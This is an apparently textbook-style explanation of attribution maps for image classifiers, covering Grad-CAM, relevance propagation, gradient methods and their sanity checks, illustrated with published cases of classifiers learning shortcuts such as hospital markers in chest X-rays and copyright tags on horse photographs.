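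The example also shows why the maps are coarse. Each of the four values stands for a quarter of the X-ray, so the map can't separate the marker from the shoulder beside it. Real networks have finer grids, but they are still coarse. For a photograph 224 pixels on each side, VGG-16 gives a 14-by-14 grid, in which each value stands for a square of 16 by 16 pixels. In a 7-by-7 grid, each value stands for 32 by 32 pixels. Stretching the grid over the photograph smooths the edges without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the coarse grid is why thin objects such as bicycles can go unmarked.

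An engineer can use feature maps from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the highlighted regions matched the class less well as the layers got shallower. They also propose Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The result is sharp, but they report that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for every class, so the fine detail is weak evidence about any particular class.

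### Doctors, nurses and hair

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to debug a version of VGG-16 that they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They trained it on the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The classifier did well on held-out photographs from the same search engine but scored only 82% in a further test. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the classifier had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

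The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose to 90% on what they describe as a more balanced test set. The new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

Their description doesn't make clear whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test photographs, so the eight-point gain may be partly due to an easier test. The list of errors also pointed to gender without any map, and a count of men and women in the training set would have done the same. The map helped by directing attention to the face and hair before anyone had thought of counting.

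### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

Hospital records can contain patterns that are harder to see than the bias in search results. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) uses 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University. The labels listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

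The researchers trained a convolutional network on combined X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

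Ranking patients only by their hospital system would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set. In most pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in that set, the two come from different hospital systems, and this rule ranks nearly all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either one, so the first network could have used the same rule.

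The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is misleading because the first figure was inflated by the network's ability to tell the NIH and Mount Sinai systems apart. Its AUC was 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone, so within a single hospital system it did about as well in Indiana as anywhere else.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two systems. They trained a network on each set and recorded its AUC.

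| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the first test. In Indiana, the networks trained on the unequal sets did worse than the one trained on the balanced set, which suggests that learning to recognise the hospital made them worse at recognising pneumonia. The evidence for this drop is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

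This experiment is confirmation by intervention, applied to the training data instead of a single image, and it provides most of the support for the study's argument. The study's attribution maps have a smaller role than later retellings suggest. They are class activation maps of the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. On individual X-rays, they highlight a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right. These tokens differ between hospitals. The maps show that a network can use the token to identify the hospital, but they can't show that the pneumonia network used it.

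The classifier also did not need the token to identify the hospital. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 squares in the 7-by-7 grid were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The token became visible in the maps only after Zech and colleagues subtracted the average map from each one. Masking the token would probably have changed little because other clues remained, just as hiding one of two patches of snow changed nothing in the earlier example. Those clues may come from the scanner, the image processing or the file compression.

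Training a separate classifier at each hospital would not solve the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

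### COVID-19 classifiers and edited X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers to find out what they had learned. Their first collection combined 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second used positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

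Both classifiers had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the collection used in training. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each classifier on the other collection, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differing definitions of "positive" did not cause it.

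A fall in AUC doesn't identify what went wrong, so DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges and corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use these features to diagnose COVID-19. The position of the diaphragm and heart in the image depends on how the patient stood.

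The researchers also generated counterfactual images, which are X-rays altered to resemble the opposite class. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, another to do the reverse, and two more to distinguish the altered X-rays from real ones. To keep the patient recognisable, they also required that altering an image and then altering it back should restore the original. Each set of networks took about a week to train on one graphics processor, compared with five hours for a classifier.

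The generated images made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the borders. An attribution map that highlights a corner doesn't show whether the marker or the darkness around it matters, whereas a counterfactual image shows the change itself. But the networks that generated the images learned from the two sets of X-rays, not from the classifier, so their changes show how the sets differ rather than what the classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues ran the altered images through the classifiers, which usually gave the opposite answer. This confirms that the classifiers respond to at least some of the changes, but it doesn't show which ones, because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together.

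The most direct evidence comes from edits to one feature at a time. When the researchers swapped the text markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about 0.0001% to almost exactly 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, and the probability rose from roughly 0.001% to 0.8%.

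These edits show that the classifier used the markers and the position of the shoulders, but also other things, since the positive X-ray with the negative marker still had a probability of almost 99%. The comparison with random patches also concerns particular X-rays, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a typical patient.

DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. About half of the performance disappeared on the other collection, and part of what remained could also come from shortcuts, because networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If the same sex has more COVID-19 cases in both places, a classifier can use that pattern and still pass a test at the second hospital. The conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured the share directly.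 In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative X-rays, which would remove the main shortcut from the data.

### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

If a classifier has learned to recognize a disease, we might expect its attribution map to highlight the disease. The study that introduced the CheXlocalize dataset tested how often this happens in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the X-rays, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark.

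The researchers tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline image. They scored the maps by overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the proportion of X-rays in which the map's highest point lies inside the outline.

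Grad-CAM generally did best, but still did worse than the second group of radiologists. On average, its overlap was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% lower. The classifier detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

However, Grad-CAM did better than the second group of radiologists on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). On consolidation, its overlap was more than twice theirs. Radiologists evidently disagree about where these findings begin and end, so the outlines are an uncertain standard for some findings.

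Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. It often covered several separate patches with one large blob. The maps came from groups of 30 networks, and for all ten findings, maps from the best single network overlapped less with the outlines. An engineer debugging a single network should therefore expect somewhat worse maps than those behind the published scores.

### When the map misses the lesion

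When a map misses the lesion, it may be misrepresenting a sound classifier, or it may be accurately showing that the classifier relies on something else. The comparison with radiologists can't distinguish between these explanations, as its researchers acknowledge. The same doubt arose earlier about the maps that missed pituitary tumours.

The link with size and shape suggests that the explanation method is causing the poor overlap. If a lesion measures 16 by 16 pixels and the map highlights the 32-by-32 square around it, the overlap is only 25%, however well the classifier has learned the disease. A thin tube that crosses several squares has even less overlap. But the map's coarseness doesn't fully explain the low hit rate for support devices. The network may partly recognise patients with tubes by other signs, such as the patient's position or the hospital's scanner. The maps matched the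 outlines better when the classifier was more confident, which is consistent with some of the misses reflecting real weaknesses in the classifier, but the correlation was only 0.29.

A map that falls on the right object doesn't prove that the classifier is sound either. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, dropped to about $10^{-20}$, yet Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as a strength, since the method withstands adversarial changes, but for debugging it is a warning, because the map looked convincing for a class to which the network gave almost no probability.

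Comparing one map with another doesn't settle which method to trust. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their standard of faithfulness and measured how closely other methods' rankings of image regions matched occlusion's across 2,510 photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is the most faithful of the three, but all the scores are low, and occlusion misses evidence that appears in more than one place.

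Editing the X-ray is a better way to test the map. An engineer can replace the lesion with healthy tissue and, in a separate edit, replace the region that the map highlights. Replacing random patches of the same size serves as a control. If only the first edit lowers the class score, the map was wrong. If only the second does, the classifier relies on something other than the lesion. If neither does, the evidence may be spread across the image, as it was for the network that identified hospitals, and the engineer has to change the training data as Zech and colleagues did. Planting a known tag in the training X-rays is a stronger test because researchers then know in advance what a correct map should show.

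Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without a map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one possible shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 X-rays in a collection from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, the networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the two classes. They detected neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Like a sepia tone, such differences are not confined to a region that an attribution map could highlight. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* takes a similar approach before training, using software to check large collections automatically and pick out X-rays for a person to examine.

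## A copyright tag on horse photographs and relevance propagation

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Its equivalent of the hospital token is a copyright tag at the bottom of about a fifth of its horse photographs, usually on the left. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that one classifier relied heavily on this tag to recognise horses. The title refers to a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its questioner's body language.

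The classifier that relied on the copyright tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design that is not a neural network. It describes small patches of the image by fixed formulas, summarises the descriptions in a long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier. The researchers compared it with a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, which they trained further on PASCAL VOC. The network did not rely on the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain colour that the software added to photographs to make them square.

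The problem was hard to spot from the test scores. For horses, the Fisher vector model had an average precision of 80.5% and the network 81.6%, where 100% would mean ranking every horse photograph above every photograph without a horse. Over all 20 classes, the network was well ahead, at 72.1% to 60.0%. The near tie on horses looks suspicious in hindsight, but the two models also nearly tied on chairs and sofas.

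Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, two reasons why only the Fisher vector model learned to use the tag. First, that model summarises eight areas of the image separately, so its linear classifier can give a large weight to a pattern that keeps appearing in one corner. Second, the neural network already had filters for animals from training on ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and a type of horse.

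### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

To confirm the fault, the researchers edited the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher vector model's score for "horse" fell, and in the published examples the model no longer recognised the horse. The high scores in the corner of its attribution map disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's prediction and map hardly changed. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model labelled it "horse".

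A stricter test would also have erased other patches of the same size. The network is a partial control, since its steady score suggests the editing did not damage the horse itself. Across the whole test set, the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses with tags than of those without, while the network showed little difference.

### Dividing the class score among the pixels

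The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score backwards through the network. It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the shares in every layer add up to the same total. This is the conservation principle, and for the pixels it means

$$\sum_p R_p = S_c$$

where $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ and $S_c$ is the class score.

To pass relevance down from neuron $j$, LRP needs a measure of how much each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to it. The usual measure is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, the activation of neuron $i$ multiplied by the weight between the two. The epsilon rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

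$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\sum_{k} z_{kj}\right)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ they would receive 30 and −29 times the relevance of neuron $j$. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 halves both figures but also loses half of the relevance, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

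A second rule counts only positive contributions, writing $z^+$ for $z$ with negative values set to zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, the tag and the horse, both with the value 1. The first hidden unit receives 3 from the tag and −1 from the horse, so its activation is 2. The second receives 1 from the tag and 3 from the horse, so its activation is 4. The output multiplies these activations by 3 and 0.5, so the two units contribute 6 and 2 to a horse score of 8.

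On the way back, both rules give the hidden units a relevance of 6 and 2. They differ in the next step. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$R_{\text{tag}} = \tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 = 9.5, \qquad R_{\text{horse}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2 = -1.5$$

and the positive rule gives

$$R_{\text{tag}} = \tfrac{3}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 = 6.5, \qquad R_{\text{horse}} = 0\cdot 6 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 2 = 1.5$$

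| | Tag | Horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule ($\varepsilon = 0$) | 9.5 | −1.5 | 8 |
| Positive rule | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Fall in score when the input is set to 0 | 6.5 | −1.5 | |

Both rules conserve the score, but the epsilon rule counts the horse as evidence against the class "horse", while the positive rule counts it as evidence for the class. Removing the horse raises the score to 9.5, as the epsilon rule implies. Removing the tag switches off the first hidden unit and lowers the score by 6.5, as the positive rule implies. Neither rule matches both results, so conservation alone does not make a relevance map faithful.

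### Why each layer needs its own rule

A black pixel usually has the value 0, so its contribution $z_{ij}$ is 0 whatever the weight, and neither rule can give it any relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with networks that play Atari games on a black background, so for the first layer they used a rule that depends only on the squared weights. In the Fisher vector model, no weights connect the patch descriptions to individual pixels. For that step they used a "flat" rule, which spreads the relevance of a patch evenly over its pixels and makes the map coarser. At layers that keep only the largest value in each square, all the relevance goes to the neuron that supplied that value.

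Relevance propagation often uses different rules for different layers of a deep network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) explains VGG-16 with the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle layers and a third rule near the pixels. The gamma rule adds $\gamma$ times the positive part of each weight to that weight. With $\gamma = 0$ it is the epsilon rule without $\varepsilon$, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the positive rule.

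LRP therefore needs no retraining, but the engineer must have access to the weights and choose the rules. A transformer's attention layers need their own rules, and some rules produce maps that barely depend on the network's upper layers. Two engineers who both report using "LRP" may have used rules that give different results, as the two rules do for the horse.

### Sorting the maps of a whole class

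Reading the maps for all 9,963 photographs at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. Manual inspection is also unreliable, since Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps from all 20 classes and missed the network's fault with aeroplanes. They found it later with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so a person can look at a few from each group.

1. Make an LRP map for every photograph of a class.
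2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid, in this case 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and divide the linked maps into groups by spectral clustering.
4. Inspect groups that stand clearly apart from the rest.

Spectral clustering starts with a table $W$ that has a 1 for each linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, $D$, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The matrix $L = D - W$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group with no links to the others. Four maps in two separate pairs give 0, 0, 2 and 2. If one link joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Real groups usually have some links between them, so SpRAy estimates the number of groups by looking for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. It rescales $L$ so that classes of different sizes can be compared.

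SpRAy found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector model's horse photographs. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the wooden hurdles at riding competitions. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Neither the photographs themselves nor the network's maps formed such distinct groups.

However, a small group of the network's relevance maps for aeroplanes had high scores along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs with copies of their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced smooth blue strips.

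They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in other ways. On photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and sky blue the least. On photographs without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, which fits the maps. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, so this fault was milder than its reliance on the tag in horse photographs.

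SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when a feature always falls in the same place. Even the horse tag formed two groups, probably because its position on the shrunken grid depends on the shape of the photograph. A randomly placed tag or a colour tint over the whole image might form no group. A fault that affects the entire class is also hard to spot, because no map looks unusual. For example, the Fisher vector model used plain sky to recognise aeroplanes, and this hardly showed in the eigenvalues.

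### Searching ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a person can't compare that many sets of eigenvalues, so Anders and colleagues gave each class a separability score. The score is high when the groups of maps lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. They applied it to VGG-16 and checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random.

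Within the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes contained a suspicious feature. In the other two sets it was nearly useless, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one. The researchers decided what counted as suspicious, so these results depend partly on their judgement.

The search found watermarks in photographs of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in photographs of stoles, and grey borders around photographs of mountain bikes. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one of them in Chinese characters. The "laptop" class stood out because it contained many nearly identical pictures of one computer.

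The most distinct group did not always reveal a fault. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 groups contained good examples, and the third showed men's bare upper bodies. Groups in this class separated best when Anders and colleagues used relevance from an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. Such layers are less sensitive to a feature's exact position, so using them may help when a feature appears in different places across images.

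They also tested SpRAy on networks trained on data with a known flaw. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for each network they gave 20% of the images of a different digit a distinctive colour. The networks scored 98% to 99% on ordinary digits. To find out which networks had learned to rely on the colour, the researchers coloured all the test digits. SpRAy gave high scores for six of the ten digits, and for five of those six, accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. It missed the digit 8, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8. The score for the digit 1 was high, but the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

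*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) instead splits an explanation into parts that correspond to different directions in a layer's activations. One part responded to a watermark in Chinese characters and separated the affected images from the others well, with an AUC of 0.909, but a person still had to recognise which part represented the watermark.

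### Models trained without labels

The same faults occur in unsupervised models, which learn from unlabeled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) studied models that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. Every model gave some right answers for the wrong reasons, and those reasons differed between models. Combining several models reduced the problem.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used methods built on LRP and concluded that such faults are widespread. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute whose scientists did the work, says they examined several common image foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the faults. A fault in one foundation model can carry over to many classifiers, and the engineers who build those classifiers may never see the photographs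 that caused it.

### Watermarks that stand out in any map

LRP maps may highlight a watermark even if the network never learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same image collection. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it could not help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

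The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Clark and colleagues made maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its pixels received about twice the average score per pixel, whichever collection the network had learned from. For LRP with the epsilon rule, the presence of the watermark explained 67% of the variation in this measure, while the collection used for training explained only 3%.

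The epsilon rule's results also depended on how the software stored brightness. When the researchers reversed the scale so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, the pictures looked the same, but the epsilon rule gave the watermark less relevance than the same area without it. A rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately still gave the watermark more relevance.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out. That may be too strong, because a watermark can affect a network that never saw one in training. The third group's AUC fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 when half of them had watermarks, so some of the relevance may be real. The researchers also ignored the sign of the relevance and used one rule throughout each network instead of a mixture. Still, their results leave little reason to treat a bright watermark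 in an LRP map as proof of a shortcut.

The horse case has stronger support. The tag stood out in the Fisher vector model's maps but not in the network's maps of the same photographs, so the tag's appearance alone can't explain the difference. Removing and adding the tag also changed the prediction, and this evidence doesn't depend on LRP. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reported confirming the effect with networks that represent uncertainty about their weights. It shows maps of two horse photographs, one highlighting the tag and the other the rider. Given Clark and colleagues' results, such maps are weak support unless removing the tag also changes the prediction.

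## Networks with randomised weights and gradient methods

One classifier's maps of a horse photograph highlighted the copyright tag and another's did not, which suggests that the maps depended on the classifier. Comparing two models on the same photograph can also test the explanation method, and the starkest comparison is between a trained network and one with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test, mainly on gradient methods, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some of the methods produced almost the same map for both networks.

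### From the plain gradient to expected gradients

Let $S$ be the class score, $x$ the photograph and $x_p$ the value of pixel $p$. The two simplest gradient maps are the plain gradient and input times gradient:

$$A^{\text{grad}}_p = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_p}, \qquad A^{\text{input}\times\text{grad}}_p = x_p\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_p}$$

In a ReLU network without constant terms, input times gradient gives the same map as the epsilon rule of relevance propagation (with $\varepsilon = 0$). In the two-input network from the horse case, both methods assign 9.5 to the tag and −1.5 to the horse.

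SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the photograph, each with different random noise $g_k$:

$$A^{\text{smooth}}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S(x+g_k)}{\partial x_p}$$

Integrated Gradients fades the photograph in from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

$$A^{\text{IG}}_p = (x_p - \bar{x}_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha$$

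Some methods average gradients because a score can saturate. For example, the score $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which depends on one input, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and input times gradient are both 0, although the input is responsible for the whole score. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is large enough to reach the slope below $x = 1$, where the gradient is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies fall there, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.02.

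With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients covers the whole path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the change in the score, as it must, because Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_p A^{\text{IG}}_p = S(x) - S(\bar{x})$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. With three steps, at $x$ = 0.67, 1.33 and 2, the example gives 0.67 instead of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, lists both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients with too few steps as prone to missing important features. If the attributions don't add up to the change in the score, as completeness requires, the engineer needs more steps.

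The choice of baseline matters, as it does for masking. A black baseline image gives a black tag no attribution, because $x_p - \bar{x}_p$ is 0. Expected gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays, averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images $X$, usually other photographs from the training set:

$$A^{\text{EG}}_p = \mathbb{E}_{X}\!\left[(x_p - X_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\bigl(X+\alpha(x-X)\bigr)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha\right]$$

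The attributions now add up to the score minus the average score of the baseline images. If the baselines in the example are 0 and 3, the baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1 and the baseline of 3 gives 0, because the function is flat between 2 and 3, so the average is 0.5. The same input to the same function can therefore get an attribution of 1 or 0.5, depending on the baselines.

### Changing the backward pass

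All the methods so far use true gradients. Guided Backpropagation and an older method, the deconvolutional network, change how the signal passes backwards through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive on the forward pass. The deconvolutional network instead blocks negative signals, whether or not the unit was active, and Guided Backpropagation applies both rules.

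| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the forward pass | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from the layer above | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| Passed on by the plain gradient | 5 | 0 | −6 |
| Passed on by the deconvolutional network | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Passed on by Guided Backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation takes no more computation than a plain gradient, but the engineer has to replace the backward step of every ReLU in the network. Its maps have sharp outlines where the plain gradient often looks like noise, which is probably why it became popular. However, their values are no longer derivatives of the class score.

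### Randomising the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down towards the pixels. They made a new map at each stage and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so explanations of its answers should look different from those for a network trained on the correct labels.

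"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. It also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), and a later version of Inception trained on X-rays of children's hands.

They compared maps using several measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM). Rank correlation, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to compare maps with occlusion maps, measures how well two maps agree on the order of the pixels. The result depends on whether the researcher first removes the signs from the scores. Suppose a map scores four regions 4, −3, 2 and −1, and after randomisation the scores are 4, 3, −2 and −1. The correlation is 0.2 with the signs and 1 without them, because the maps are then identical.

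SSIM compares small windows at the same position in the two maps and averages the results. For each window it multiplies two factors, one for the means and one for the pattern:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_1 m_2}{c_1 + m_1^2 + m_2^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,v_{12}}{c_2 + v_1 + v_2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two maps' mean scores in the window, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their variances, and $v_{12}$ is their covariance, which is high when the maps rise and fall together. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps have an SSIM of 1. To calibrate the measure, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise and got values very close to 0.

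They concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. SmoothGrad's maps also changed a lot, though according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) they came to look something like a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which is built on it, failed because their maps didn't change however many layers were random. On the hand X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps of a trained network and an entirely random one were almost identical.

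Grad-CAM passed, but not clearly on every measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high, close to the values for the two methods that failed. A coarse, smooth map may score high on SSIM simply because it has little detail that could change.

The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, and the maps were still similar by SSIM and unsigned rank correlation. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0 and gets an attribution of 0 whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) includes a map for a network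 fitted to randomised data in which a 3 is still visible. A modified version of input times gradient removes the 3.

### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same failure in many more methods that alter the backward pass, including the deconvolutional network and most versions of relevance propagation. They also proved why it happens for the positive rule.

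Passing relevance down one layer multiplies the list of relevance scores by a matrix, which has no negative entries under the positive rule. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each sends 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. The explanation for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the one for "dog" as (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers, they are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which are nearly identical, and a deep network has many more layers.

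Apart from a few exceptional cases, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. The list that comes out then has the same proportions whatever list goes in at the top. The upper layers can change only the map's overall scale, which software removes when it adjusts the map for display. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, a matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the lists for "cat" and "dog" by the same angle, so they remain as different as they were at the start.

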